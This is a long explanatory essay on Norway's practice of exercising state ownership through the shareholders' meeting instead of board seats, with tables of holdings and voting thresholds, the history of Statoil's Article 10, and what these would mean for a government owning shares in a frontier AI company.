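# State ownership exercised through the shareholders' meeting instead of board seats: the Norwegian model and frontier AI companies

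## How a state can own a company without sitting on its board

A government that owns some or all of a company's shares has to decide how to use the votes that come with them. It can put its own officials, or people who answer to them, on the company's board, where they help run the business. It can also keep its officials off the board and use its authority only by voting at the shareholders' meeting, which can be called "arm's-length ownership". Norway's government owns stakes in nearly seventy companies, including the country's largest oil company and its largest bank, and its policy is to stay off their boards.

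The practice is now relevant to artificial intelligence because some people, mostly in the United States, have proposed that governments take stakes in frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. A government that bought such a stake would have to decide how to deal with the board, and Norway has published its approach in unusual detail.

### Who decides what

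A Norwegian limited company has three bodies: the general meeting, the board and the general manager. The general meeting is where shareholders formally vote. It elects directors, sets their pay, approves the annual accounts, decides the dividend, chooses the auditor, and votes on changes to the share capital and the articles of association (the company's founding rules). The board manages the company. It sets plans and budgets, monitors the finances, and appoints and supervises the general manager (called the chief executive in most English-speaking countries), who runs the business from day to day. The Norwegian Government's *How state ownership is exercised*, the third part of a white paper on ownership that the government sent to parliament in October 2022, explains that directors and the general manager face personal liability, both civil and criminal, for how they do their work.

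The break-up of Kongsberg Gruppen, a defence and maritime technology company in which the state holds 50.004 percent, is an example. In October 2025 the company announced that its board wanted to split off the maritime business and list it on the stock exchange. Company law leaves the decision on a demerger to the shareholders, so they voted on the plan on 22 January 2026 at an extraordinary general meeting (one held between the annual meetings to settle a particular matter). The state voted in favour. Kongsberg Maritime began trading in Oslo on 23 April, and every shareholder received shares in it in proportion to their existing holding, so the state now has 50.004 percent of both companies. Management still decides which orders the maritime business takes and whom it hires, as it did before the split, without a shareholder vote.

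According to *Statens eierrapport 2025*, the annual State Ownership Report of the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries, the state gave the plan its provisional support before the company announced it. A demerger needs a two-thirds majority, and the state had enough votes to block the plan, though not to guarantee its approval, so the board had good reason to consult the state first. The state exercised legal authority only at the January vote, but its influence began months earlier.

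### The minister and the general meeting

The Norwegian rule is based on section 5-1 of the Limited Liability Companies Act: "The shareholders exercise supreme authority in the company through the general meeting." The Norwegian Government concludes from this that the general meeting stands above the board and may instruct it, even on a single matter, and that the board must in principle comply unless the instruction breaks the law, the articles or the equal treatment of shareholders. The Government also concludes that the minister, who votes the state's shares, has no authority in the company outside the general meeting. A minister's phone call asking the general manager to keep a factory open therefore has no force as an order, but the same request can bind the board if the general meeting passes it as a resolution.

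In practice the state seldom wants to go that far. The government says it is cautious about instructing companies on individual matters, for several reasons. An instruction makes it less clear who is responsible, and could make the state liable for more than the capital it has invested, which is normally the limit. Directors may take an instruction as a sign that the owner no longer trusts them, and resign. The minister may also have to answer in parliament for a decision that ordinarily belongs to the board. This caution is a policy rather than a legal limit, but much of the Norwegian model depends on it, because a majority owner who issued instructions at every meeting would be running the company even without board seats.

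The Norwegian Government's *Introduction and summary* to the white paper says that the state "is not represented on the boards." The state helps choose the directors and assesses them every year, but they must look after the interests of the company and all its shareholders. Separate rules bar most politicians and many civil servants from becoming directors. Between general meetings, the ministry and the company talk regularly in what the government calls the owner dialogue. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *How state ownership is exercised* (2023), a short public summary of the policy, describes the state's comments in these talks as input, "not instructions or orders".

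The Storting, Norway's parliament, also has no direct relationship with the companies. Under Article 19 of the constitution, the government administers the state's shares, and the Storting can instruct the government about them. A parliamentary resolution about a company binds that company only if the general meeting adopts it or parliament turns it into a statute. The minister cannot buy or sell shares without the Storting's authorisation. In January 2025 the ministry sold its whole holding in the engineering company Aker Solutions, for about NOK 963 million, under an authorisation that the Storting had given in the budget.

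Dingsøyr (2026) sums up this arrangement with a joke in *En general uten hær* ("A general without an army"), a profile of the trade minister, Cecilie Myrseth, for the newspaper *Klassekampen*. The joke is that she manages a trillion kroner in listed shares and is not allowed to touch them. It is fair in that she may not sell the shares or give orders, but it leaves out her vote. Voting is her only formal power, and it is substantial in companies where the state has a majority.

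These arrangements have lasted. Every parliamentary term since 2002 has brought a new white paper on ownership, and Øvrebø and Veierland (2025), in *State Ownership Policies*, a presentation for a World Bank event, described a broad cross-party consensus behind the policy. The parties agree more on how the state should behave as an owner than on how much it should own. The white paper before the 2022 one treated reducing state ownership as a goal in itself, and the 2022 government dropped that goal. The 2022 policy is still in force. The ownership report for 2025 refers to it, and the Norwegian Government's *State ownership* page lists no successor. If the custom holds, the parliament elected in September 2025 will get a new white paper.

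### What the state owns, and why

At the end of 2025, 13 ministries held the state's shares in 68 companies, which employed over 333,000 people. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries valued the shares at NOK 1,296 billion, or roughly $140 billion. This total is rough because it adds the market value of the listed companies to the book value of the unlisted ones, and book value can be far from what a buyer would pay. The October 2022 white paper counted 70 companies, 12 ministries and NOK 1,179 billion, so the number of companies has changed little and their nominal value has risen by about a tenth. The number of companies has since risen to 69, according to the ministry's *What the State owns* (2026), which now lists Kongsberg Maritime.

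Two thirds of that value sits in seven listed companies:

| Company | Business | State's share | Value of the state's share, end of 2025 (NOK billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinor | Oil and gas | 67% | 406 |
| DNB Bank | Banking | 34% | 141 |
| Kongsberg Gruppen | Defence and maritime technology | 50.004% | 114 |
| Telenor | Telecommunications | 53.97% | 108 |
| Norsk Hydro | Aluminium | 34.26% | 53 |
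| Yara International | Fertiliser | 36.21% | 38 |
| Akastor | Investment in oil services | 12.08% | 0.4 |

Except in Akastor, where the state no longer claims any special reason to be an owner, each of these holdings is just above a third, a half or two thirds. Under company law, holdings above these levels let a shareholder block major changes, win ordinary votes, and pass major changes alone, respectively.

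The government sorts the companies by what it wants from them. Category 1 companies mainly compete with others, and the goal for them is the highest possible return over time "in a sustainable manner". There were 20 of them in March 2026, worth NOK 1,073 billion to the state, and the trade ministry's ownership department looks after most of them. The 44 companies in Category 2 mainly do not compete, and the goal for them is to achieve a public policy aim as efficiently as possible. The ministry responsible for the policy usually holds the shares. Category 2 includes the regional health authorities, which provide the country's specialist health care, the railway infrastructure company, several theatres and the wine and spirits monopoly. Its companies employ more people than those in Category 1 (about 186,000 against 147,000) but are worth only NOK 222 billion, and in 2025 they received NOK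 271 billion from the state in grants and payments for services. Four other companies fall outside both categories.

The government keeps a company's category separate from its reasons for owning it. It holds shares in both Kongsberg and Telenor partly for national security, listing civil protection and emergency preparedness among its reasons. Both companies are nevertheless in Category 1, and the state's goal as owner of each is return. The white paper says that the state should use means other than ownership, such as regulation, to pursue concerns that do not follow from its goal as owner.

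A company selling access to frontier AI models competes with others, so under the Norwegian test it would be in Category 1, even if the government bought in mainly for security reasons. Doing AI work does not by itself determine the category. Simula Research Laboratory, a wholly state-owned institute that was chosen in 2025 to lead a national AI research centre, is in Category 2 because its task is research for the public good.

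### The pension fund is a different thing

Outside Norway, the phrase "Norwegian state ownership" is more likely to bring to mind the country's oil fund, which American proposals for public funds that would hold AI shares often cite. The oil fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, is a separate holding with a different purpose. The Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025) describes that purpose as saving to support future pension spending and to spread the use of petroleum revenue over the long term. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the fund and invests it abroad, in small stakes in thousands of companies. A smaller sister fund, the Government Pension Fund Norway, invests only in the Nordic countries.

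The oil fund is far larger than the portfolio of companies that the ministries own directly. European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management* reported that the fund's assets grew by more than NOK 1,500 billion in 2025. That growth alone exceeded the value of the ministries' portfolio. But the fund has little power over any one company. An investor with one or two percent of the votes can join a protest at a general meeting, and occasionally tip a close result, but it does not choose the board. With 67 percent of Equinor, the state can win any vote that company law puts to the shareholders, subject to the rules that protect the minority. The oil fund may be a useful precedent for sharing the profits of AI with the public, but it offers little guidance on how a government might control an AI company.

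Some money passes from the state's company portfolio to the oil fund, including Equinor's dividend to the state, about NOK 34.7 billion in 2025. The fund also receives the cash flow from the state's direct shares in offshore oil and gas licences, about NOK 243 billion that year. OE Digital's *Norwegian Oil Licenses Value at $150b* reported that these shares were worth NOK 1.41 trillion. They are held separately from both the fund and the portfolio, but Petoro, the company that manages them for the state, is one of the portfolio's 68 companies, with a book value of NOK 56 million.

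### The question for a frontier AI company

If a government held a large block of shares in a frontier AI company and followed the Norwegian rule, it could vote at the general meeting on the election of directors, a merger, an issue of new shares or a change to the company's purpose as defined in its articles. The meeting would not normally decide whether to start a large training run or release a new model, how much computing power to give safety research, or how to respond to a worrying test result, because these are management matters for the board and the general manager. The general meeting could in principle instruct the board on any of them, but the Norwegian state, under its own policy, would be reluctant to do so, and a resolution takes time to arrange. This leaves open which of the company's decisions a state with shares but no board seat could still influence, and whether it could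 do so before they were made.

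## Deciding whether officials should sit on the board

A government that wants to influence a company's decisions before they are made can ask for a seat on the board. Directors read the papers in advance, question the managers and vote on plans and budgets. Large private investors often ask for a seat, and a government that put billions into an AI company could do the same. Norway's government does not put its officials on boards, even in companies it owns outright, where no other shareholder could object.

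### Whom Norway keeps off boards

Norway's formal rule bars only some officials from a company's board. According to the Norwegian Government, it applies to civil servants and senior officials who work in a ministry, or another central government body, that regularly considers matters of material importance to the company or its industry. As the government words it, the rule depends on what the employer does, regardless of the individual's own job. Someone who handles staff pensions at the energy ministry could not join the board of Equinor, because the ministry regularly deals with oil. An official at the culture ministry probably could, but could not join the board of a theatre that the ministry funds.

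The government says it keeps officials off company boards to prevent doubts about their impartiality and to avoid "constellations that weaken trust in the public administration's decisions". Both reasons concern the ministry more than the company. If an energy ministry official sat on the board of a company that won a licence from the ministry, rival bidders would have grounds to doubt the award, even if the official had played no part in it.

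Politicians come under separate rules. The Storting has decided that its members should not take office in companies subject to its control, unless they seem unlikely to stand for re-election. Ministers and their political staff face a broader ban. The current text, in the Prime Minister's Office (Statsministerens kontor) handbook *Håndbok for politisk ledelse* (2026), bars them from outside posts, and from financial interests or ties that could give people good reason to doubt their impartiality.

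| Who | What they may not do | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in a ministry or agency that regularly handles matters important to the company or its industry | Join that company's board | None listed in the white paper |
| Members of the Storting | Take office in companies subject to the Storting's control | Members who seem unlikely to stand for re-election |
| The prime minister, ministers, state secretaries and political advisers | Hold any outside post, paid or unpaid | Posts to which the prime minister or the prime minister's chief of staff consents |

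Norway's Disqualification Act also lets the state temporarily ban departing politicians and officials from starting a new job or working on particular matters. According to Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Statens personalhåndbok*, the state's personnel handbook, an independent board decides on these bans for politicians, and the appointing authority decides for officials. A government buying into an AI company would need a similar rule to stop the official who negotiated the price from joining the company's board a month later.

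The general policy of staying off boards goes further than these eligibility rules. A footnote in the white paper extends it to "other governing bodies" and names no exceptions. A culture ministry official who joined Equinor's board would therefore sit as an individual, with the same duties as any other director. Ministries do take a direct part in the nomination committees that propose board candidates to the shareholders, and the state normally puts forward one of its own employees to serve on them.

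Norwegians have no general objection to directors who come from a particular group. In many Norwegian companies, employees elect some of the directors, who keep their jobs there. Officials are a special case because their employer, the state, has powers over the company beyond those of a shareholder. It may license, fund or inspect the company, or buy from it.

The white paper cites the personnel handbook, not a company statute, as the source of the rule for officials. The handbook sets out the state's policies as an employer and covers about 200 agencies with more than 170,000 staff. Another government could therefore adopt the rule for its own staff without changing its company law, but a later government might be able to drop it without passing a statute. Private investors who relied on the rule when investing in an AI company would want it written into a contract or the company's articles.

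### Where the rule came from

The government traces the rule for officials to a recommendation from the Storting's 1969–70 session on appointing civil servants to boards, councils and similar bodies. The limit on members of parliament comes from a 1976–77 recommendation on how the Storting monitors the public administration.

The Kings Bay affair, a few years earlier, might seem to be the origin. In November 1962 an explosion killed 21 men in a coal mine at Ny-Ålesund, in the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. The state owned the mining company, and the opposition blamed the government for failures in supervising the mine. In August 1963 the Storting passed a motion of no confidence, and Einar Gerhardsen's Labour government resigned. Labour returned to office about a month later.

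The affair made Norwegian politicians argue about how far a minister should answer for a company that has its own board, and the rule on officials followed within seven years. This makes a connection plausible, but the white paper gives only the need for impartiality as the reason for the rule and does not mention the mine. Kings Bay is probably best treated as background, unless the parliamentary papers of 1969–70 show that members had it in mind.

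The mining company had its own board, but this did not save the government. If a partly state-owned AI company caused a serious accident, members of parliament would probably hold the minister responsible whether or not an official sat on the board. A government that stays off the board to escape blame may give up influence and still be blamed.

Managers of state companies had their own reasons for wanting distance from government, and Melin, in *Valtionyhtiöiden valvonta Norjassa ja Ruotsissa* ("The control of state companies in Norway and Sweden"), described a lively debate about this in non-socialist countries. Managers argued that if bureaucracy or political responsibility tied them down, they would not dare to take the risks and make the far-reaching decisions that business requires. Melin thought they often had a point. Their argument is about the company's performance, whereas the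 Norwegian government defends its rule by pointing to trust in public decisions. In AI, the two arguments can support opposite choices. A government might want a frontier AI company to be more cautious than its competitors, and it would then count the managers' complaint as a reason for taking a seat.

### Sweden, Finland and Denmark

Nordic countries differ on whether officials sit on boards. Sweden's ministries have long placed their own employees on the boards of state-owned companies, alongside directors recruited from business. These officials have the same legal duties as the other directors but receive no fee. In Finland, officials from the department of the Prime Minister's Office that manages many of the state's holdings have served on company boards, including that of the listed airline Finnair. Denmark has been closer to Norway, and its governments have generally avoided putting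 officials from the owning ministry on boards.

These are descriptions of practice, and each country revises its written policy from time to time, so a government copying one should check the conditions in the current version. Sweden and Finland resemble Norway in company law, administrative traditions and attachment to professional boards, but they decided that an official can be a proper director. Norway's rule is therefore a choice, and a government could reject it without rejecting the rest of the Norwegian approach.

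### What the OECD recommends

The closest thing to an international standard is a set of guidelines on state-owned enterprises from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD issued them in 2005, replaced them in July 2015 and revised them on 3 May 2024, according to the background note in its *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2025). The guidelines are a recommendation, and governments that sign up to them agree to "take due account" of them. The OECD's next progress report is due in 2029.

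The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance*, which ministers adopted in May 2024, states that the guidelines are non-binding and do not override domestic law. They are also "outcomes-based", meaning that they set out the intended results and leave each government to decide how to reach them. The Recommendation acknowledges that countries still differ considerably in how far they implement the guidelines.

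The OECD expects the state to vote at general meetings and to choose directors through a transparent, merit-based process. None of the three editions of its guidelines requires governments to keep officials off boards. In its commentary on the 2005 edition, it warned against electing too many directors from the state administration. In 2015 it added that all directors, including any public officials, should be chosen for their qualifications and carry the same legal responsibilities, which assumes that some directors will be officials. It is stricter about ministers, who it says should not be directors because nobody could be confident of their independence. Swedish and Norwegian practice are both compatible with this guidance.

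Norway's white paper claims that the state's conduct as an owner is "essentially in accordance" with the OECD guidelines, but it refers to the 2015 edition because it predates the 2024 revision. The 2024 edition adds a chapter on sustainability, and its chapter on boards covers their composition as well as their responsibilities. These changes do not make Norway's exclusion of officials from boards an international norm. A government that adopted the exclusion could say it was going further than the OECD asks.

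According to the Norwegian government, the OECD's recommendations on fair competition include a clear separation between the state's role as owner and its other roles. An official from a ministry's ownership unit could join a board without breaching this principle, but an official from the agency that regulates the company would be a much more awkward choice.

The OECD guidelines can apply to a company even if no officials sit on its board. The OECD counts a company as state-owned if the state has most of the voting rights or "an equivalent degree of control", such as the power to appoint a majority of directors. Veto rights can also be enough, including those attached to a "golden share", a special share that gives its holder particular powers. A government with ten percent of an AI company and a golden share might therefore control it by the OECD's definition, depending on what the golden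 share allowed it to block. Genuine regulation does not normally count as control. Nor does a stake that the state holds indirectly through a pension fund or asset manager to which it has assigned the votes, so AI shares that a public wealth fund held on those terms would not count either.

The OECD also warns against both too much and too little involvement by the state as owner. Politically motivated interference blurs responsibility and makes companies less efficient. An owner that is too passive or distant weakens the incentives of managers and staff and makes it more likely that insiders will serve their own interests. Norway tries to avoid both problems by being an active owner without putting officials on boards. A government that copied only the ban on officials, and not Norway's other practices, such as assessing every board each year, could become too passive or distant.

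### The case for a seat

The main attraction of putting officials on the board is that the state gets information early. In companies that have other shareholders, the Norwegian state normally gets no more information than they do. The board may share more with a large shareholder if it has reasonable grounds, for example when a deal depends on that shareholder's vote. A director routinely gets the board papers. An official on the board of a frontier AI company could therefore hear about a large training run before its budget was settled, or about a worrying test result before the company released the model.

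A director can also object at the meeting where the decision is made. The Norwegian ministries have to raise their concerns in the owner dialogue, usually at quarterly meetings where the board decides who represents the company. A frontier AI company may train and release several models in a year, so a concern raised at the next quarterly meeting could easily come too late.

The benefits of a board seat are limited. Directors generally owe the company loyalty and confidentiality, so an official who read about a dangerous test result might not be free to tell the minister. The details vary between countries, and the company may be able to consent to sharing. Without such an arrangement, the seat informs the official but not the rest of the government. A single director on a board of ten can also be outvoted every time and still share responsibility for the board's decisions. A state with a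 majority stake could elect enough officials to win votes, but the ministry would then be running the company.

The OECD's worry about distant owners is a stronger argument for a seat. The OECD points out that state-owned companies may not face the threats of takeover and bankruptcy that discipline managers elsewhere, so someone has to watch the managers closely. This applies less to a frontier AI company if private investors hold most of the shares and rivals are close behind, because its managers will already be under heavy pressure to perform. But the investors have less reason to press them about dangers that would fall mostly on the public. A director from the government could ask about those dangers when nobody else on the board had an incentive to.

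### The case against a seat

Norwegian counties also own companies, and *Vurderinger knyttet til at fylkeskommunalt ansatte har styreverv i selskaper* (2023) sets out the risks when county employees become directors of them. The memo is by Konsek, a secretariat that serves local authorities' oversight committees. The employees may feel torn between their employer and the company, and their relations with superiors and politicians can become awkward. They may have to pay damages personally, even if the company has liability insurance for its directors. They also become unable to do parts of their ordinary job, because the law on impartiality disqualifies them from preparing or deciding county business that involves the company, such as grants, leases and purchases of goods and services.

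Disqualification would disrupt governments' work on AI, because they have few officials who understand frontier models well and need them to test models, draft rules, advise on export controls and decide what to buy. Each of those officials who became a director would have to withdraw from government work that affected the company. Withdrawing might not be enough, because rival AI companies would still see that the body writing their rules had an employee on a competitor's board. The Norwegian test would exclude most of these officials anyway, since they work for bodies that regularly handle matters important to the industry, and those who remained eligible would mostly be the ones who knew least about AI.

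A seat also blurs responsibility. Suppose an official voted to release a model that later helped criminals attack hospitals. The government would have to investigate a decision that its own employee had supported. If the official had voted against the release and lost, ministers would have to explain why they did nothing when one of their officials knew of the danger. If the official had kept quiet because of the duty of confidentiality, the public might find that even harder to accept. The OECD also notes that regulators run into friction inside government when they act against companies that the government controls. This can happen without any official on the board, but with a seat, regulators might also have to pursue a colleague.

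Putting an official on the board would also make it harder for the state to sell shares. Board members of listed companies regularly learn things that could move the share price, and insider trading law generally forbids trading on them. The Norwegian government says it will not act unlawfully on information that other shareholders lack. A ministry with an official on the board would have to keep that person out of its decisions about buying and selling shares, and convince the market that it had done so.

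Keeping officials off the board does not remove the underlying conflict, because the same ministry may still be the company's owner, customer and regulator. Norway's white paper recommends that ministries in this position keep ownership staff organisationally separate from staff doing other work, hold separate meetings with the company for each role, and state in their letters which role they are writing in. Companies, in turn, should say which role a question or comment is addressed to. These practices take more work than a ban on directorships and are harder for an outsider to check, but they probably matter more for AI, where a government may be buying, testing and regulating the same model in the same month.

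### Choosing between them

A government could take a middle course between the full Norwegian ban and giving a ministry official a vote. It could allow officials on the board, as Sweden and Finland do, but only those from an ownership unit with no say over AI regulation or purchasing. This would reduce the conflicts that Konsek describes, but confidentiality would still be a problem, and the government would still be embarrassed if the company did something harmful with the official's support. It could also nominate a director from outside government, such as a retired safety engineer, whose only tie to the government would be the nomination. The Norwegian state comes close to this when it elects directors for their expertise. The Norwegian Government's guidelines on board elections, *Retningslinjer for styrevalg* (November 2023), required ministries to document the process, including who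 proposed each new candidate. A government that nominated outsiders would need some rule of this kind, because a minister can give a directorship to a political ally as easily as to an official.

The choice depends heavily on what the government wants the seat for. If it wants the company to be well run, the Norwegian case for keeping officials off the board is persuasive, since good directors do not need to be officials. If it wants to learn early about dangerous capabilities, putting an official on the board is a clumsy method, because the official may not be able to pass the information on and may have to give up the government work in which it would be useful. Giving the government a right to receive test results would work better. If it wants to stop particular decisions, it needs a right of veto or a law, since one vote among ten will rarely be enough.

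The case for keeping officials off a frontier AI company's board is strong, but only if the government gets the rights it needs to oversee the company in some other way. Norway can rely partly on its statutes and on long-established practices between ministries and companies. A government buying a minority stake in an existing AI company would have neither, and it would be in the best position to negotiate for these rights before it paid for the shares.

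## Writing the state's rights into the articles before it invests

The more of a company a government buys, the less it needs to negotiate before it pays. A state with two thirds of the shares can rewrite the articles at any time, but one with ten percent gets only the rights the other shareholders agree to give it. Once they have its money, they have little reason to give it more.

### What each size of holding can decide

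In Norway a shareholder's formal power grows in steps. The Norwegian Government lists four of them, each measured in both share capital and votes:

| Holding | What the holder can do |
|---|---|
| More than one third | Stop any decision that needs a two-thirds majority |
| More than half | Approve the accounts and the dividend, elect directors and set their pay, choose the auditor |
| Two thirds or more | Change the articles, merge or split the company, raise or reduce its capital, issue convertible loans, dissolve it |
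| Nine tenths or more | Force the remaining shareholders to sell |

A holding of just over one third, called a blocking minority, lets the state protect the rights it already has in the articles but not add new ones. A government planning to buy 34 percent of a company therefore has most to gain from settling the articles before it invests.

A change to the articles needs two thirds of the votes cast and two thirds of the share capital represented at the meeting. Suppose 100 shares are represented, and the holders of 60 vote for a change, 20 vote against and 20 abstain. The change has 75 percent of the votes cast but only 60 percent of the capital, so it fails. A state with more than a third of the capital at the meeting can therefore block a change by abstaining, without openly opposing the board. The capital requirement also limits the power of founders whose shares carry extra votes, because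 those votes do not count as extra capital.

These steps come from Norwegian law. A government buying into a company registered in another country would have to check that country's thresholds before deciding how many shares to buy.

### How attendance changes the arithmetic

When some shareholders miss a meeting, the votes of those who take part count for more. If the state holds 34 percent and 70 percent of the shares are represented, the state casts 48.6 percent of the votes. It then needs allies with just over one percent of the company's shares to win an ordinary vote. If attendance falls below 68 percent, which is twice its holding, the state has a majority on its own.

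A shareholder can block a decision that needs a two-thirds majority when attendance is below three times its holding, and can pass one alone when attendance is at most one and a half times its holding. The table assumes one vote per share and no abstentions.

| Holding | Attendance below which it can block a two-thirds decision | Attendance below which it has a majority | Highest attendance at which it can pass a two-thirds decision alone |
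|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 34% | Always can | 68% | 51% |
| 50.004% | Always can | Always has | 75% |
| 67% | Always can | Always has | Always can |

Low attendance helps a large holder much more than a small one. The Norwegian state's 36.21 percent of Yara becomes a majority of the votes cast whenever attendance drops below about 72 percent, which could easily happen in a listed company with many small shareholders. A 5 percent holder casts only 7.1 percent of the votes at 70 percent attendance. It can block a two-thirds decision only if attendance is below 15 percent, which is very unlikely in a company with any other large investors.

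Attendance tends to be high where a few holders own most of the shares, because each knows its votes matter. If the founders and main backers of an AI company held most of it, nearly every share would probably be represented at an important meeting, and 34 percent of the shares would give the state about 34 percent of the votes. A government should plan on full attendance and not rely on low turnout to increase its share of the votes.

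### What the articles can take from a board

Norway's Public Limited Liability Companies Act, in the English translation published by the stock exchange group Euronext, requires the articles to state the company's business, its share capital, the number of directors and the matters for the annual meeting. A company that does not aim to make a profit for its shareholders must also state what will happen to any profit, and to its capital if it closes. According to the Norwegian Government, owners may regulate other matters in the articles unless a particular statute prevents it.

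The purpose clause, which states the company's business, sets the outer limit on what the board may do, but it is usually loose. The clause the Storting approved in 1972 for Statoil, the state oil company now called Equinor, covered finding petroleum and producing, transporting, processing and selling it. Trude Meland recounts in *The “Statoil article”*, a history written for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, that the owner quietly widened the clause at the company's first general meeting, on 18 September 1972, by adding "other business which bears a natural relation to this". A clause that let a company develop AI "and related products" would restrain its board just as little.

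A cap on borrowing is more exact, because an accountant can check it. The articles might let the board borrow up to a fixed sum, or a fixed multiple of the company's equity, and require a shareholder vote for anything more. A cap also slows expansion that depends on borrowing, such as building large plants. It would do less to slow a company that sold shares to raise money or rented its computers under long contracts.

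Owners can also name particular decisions, called reserved matters, that the board may not take alone. These can be very narrow. Article 9 of Statkraft's *Articles of association* requires the state-owned power company to write to the energy ministry if it changes certain industrial power contracts in a way that seriously harms employment in the communities where the power is to be used. The rule covers only contracts that the company signed as a result of political decisions. Managers can tell fairly easily whether a decision falls under it, and everything else remains theirs to decide.

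Reserved matters bind the board, but not always the people it deals with. Lovdata's *Act relating to state-owned enterprises* (1991), an English translation of the law on a special kind of wholly state-owned company, has a typical rule on this. If someone acting for the enterprise exceeds their powers, the contract still holds unless the other side knew, or ought to have known, and it would be dishonest to rely on it. The owner can dismiss a board that signed a forbidden contract, but may be unable to cancel the contract. If a board published an AI model against the owner's wishes, nobody could reverse the release.

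An article is also secure only if the other shareholders lack the votes to remove it. If the state holds ten percent, they can add a reserved matter to win its investment and delete it a year later. A state with such a small stake needs a firmer basis, such as a contract with the company and its main shareholders, a golden share whose holder must consent to the change, or a statute. In its 2000–01 session, the Storting passed such a statute for Petoro, the company that manages the state's oil and gas licences. Section 11-7 of the petroleum law lists matters that Petoro's board must submit to the general meeting, so a minister cannot drop the requirement by voting to change the articles.

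### The Statoil article

The best-known Norwegian reserved matter dates from when the state owned every share. In 1972 the Storting voted unanimously to create Statoil, and wanted it to have commercial freedom while remaining under parliamentary control. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, the original plan was to submit matters of principle or great financial weight separately to the Storting, but the company began work before the politicians had settled how to do this. Meland traces the later conflict to that omission. The Conservatives, who had wanted a holding company without operations of its own, pressed for tighter control, while Labour wanted a fully integrated oil company with little interference from parliament.

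The argument became a political crisis in the spring of 1974, when the Storting was due to approve the company's articles. Meland writes that it almost brought down the government and led the board to resign. Statoil's *Annual Report and Accounts 1974* records that the chairman, Jens Christian Hauge, and two other directors left at the general meeting that June. The state faced this crisis even as sole owner because it had put off writing the rules. Statoil had only 118 employees at the end of that year.

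Article 10 was the compromise. As the company quoted it in 1974, the board had to put before the general meeting all matters likely to have "important political aspects or aspects of principle", or important social and economic effects. Meland dates the Storting's approval to March 1974, but the company's report, signed the following February, gives June. June fits better with the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's (2019) date of 12 June for a companion resolution, which required the government to present the Storting with a white paper on Statoil's plans every year.

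The drafters did not leave the board to guess what counted as political. In its annual report for 1983, Statoil printed the articles in English, with a list of examples:

- the plan for the following year, and any essential change to it
- longer-term plans, including large stakes in other companies
- anything likely to need more government money
- new types of activity, and where to put important parts of the business
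- taking part in new petroleum fields, in Norway or abroad
- half-yearly reports on the company's activities

The board had to submit these matters to the ministry in writing, if possible well before the meeting. The general meeting could then take note of a proposal, approve it or alter it. Since the minister cast all the votes, the decision was the minister's, and the submission could stay confidential.

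Under Article 10, if the board had no chance to submit an urgent matter to the general meeting first, it could decide and then promptly notify the meeting. This exception would seldom have mattered at Statoil, because an oil company plans its large projects over years and Statoil normally settled each year's plan at a meeting in the spring of the year before. A company that decides within weeks whether to release a product might use the exception routinely.

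Ministers rarely overruled the company. Meland, drawing on a 1985 study by the legal scholar Ola Mestad, counts three instructions in the article's first decade, all in 1982–83 under a non-socialist government. They concerned a platform component for the Heimdal gas field, Statoil's work on the Danish continental shelf and the field centre at Oseberg. The low number could mean that the article changed little, or that the board, knowing its plans would reach the minister, dropped the ones the minister would dislike. Other state companies, including the broadcaster NRK and the postal service, adopted similar articles, which suggests that ministries found them useful.

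Statoil's Article 10 lasted 27 years. According to Statoil's page on its ownership, the company removed the article when private investors came in, and listed its shares on 18 June 2001. Meland dates the listing to 26 April, but Oil & Gas Journal's *OTC told privatized Statoil won't be old firm in 'a new dress'* (2001) gives that as the day the Storting approved the listing.

### Telling the ministry before the board decides

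Norway's 1991 law on state enterprises, which only the state may own, contains a simpler version of the same idea. Under section 23, the board must submit a matter to the ministry in writing before deciding it if the matter is likely to have a significant bearing on the enterprise's purpose or would significantly change its nature. If the enterprise has a corporate assembly, a body between the owner and the board that includes employees' representatives, the board must enclose the assembly's statement. The articles may specify which matters the duty covers.

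Section 23 requires notice but does not mention consent. The ministry receives the papers, and if it objects, it has to act through the general meeting, where it holds every vote. For a sole owner, notice is almost as good as a veto if it arrives early enough for the minister to call a meeting. The same notice gives a minority shareholder only a chance to object. Before a government buying 15 percent of a company accepts a right to notice instead of a right of consent, it should ask what it could do in the days after notice arrives.

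Section 24 of the law also requires the enterprise to send the ministry the minutes of each board meeting within 14 days. The Norwegian Government does not normally consider the minutes sufficient to keep the owner informed about a specific matter. They arrive after the board has made its decision, and they can leave out much of what the directors knew.

A third Norwegian device covers limited companies that the state owns outright. The King in Council, meaning the government as a whole, may review board decisions on very large investments, or on reorganisations that greatly change the workforce, if important social considerations require it. This power goes further than section 23 because it lets the government revisit the board's decisions. A minister who used it would be responsible for the result, which may help explain why ministers had never done so by the time of the 2022 white paper.

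### Who may act for the state

A right in the articles is of little use if nobody has authority to exercise it in time. The Norwegian minister votes the state's shares, but needs consent from the Storting (parliament) to buy or sell them, or to take part in a capital increase or support another transaction that would change the state's ownership percentage. Article 75 of the constitution, which gives the Storting power over spending, separately requires its consent before the state puts in money.

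On 4 February 2016, for example, Statoil's board announced a plan to let shareholders take their dividends as new shares at a discount, which would have reduced the percentage held by any shareholder who took cash. The Norwegian Ministry of Petroleum and Energy (2016), which then held the state's shares, told the Storting that it had known of the plan beforehand and had supported it subject to the Storting's later consent. The ministry proposed an arrangement that would keep the state's stake at 67 percent. The general meeting was due on 11 May, so the ministry had about three months to obtain the Storting's consent.

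A young technology company may want to close a funding round much faster than parliament can authorize the state to buy shares. Suppose the state holds 34 percent and the company issues new shares equal to two percent of the existing ones. If the state buys none, its holding falls to exactly one third, and it loses its blocking minority, which requires more than a third. Under Norwegian law the state could vote the issue down, since raising capital requires a two-thirds majority, but doing so every time it lacked parliament's authority would leave the company short of money. The government would do better to ask parliament for standing authority, with a spending limit, before it buys its first share.

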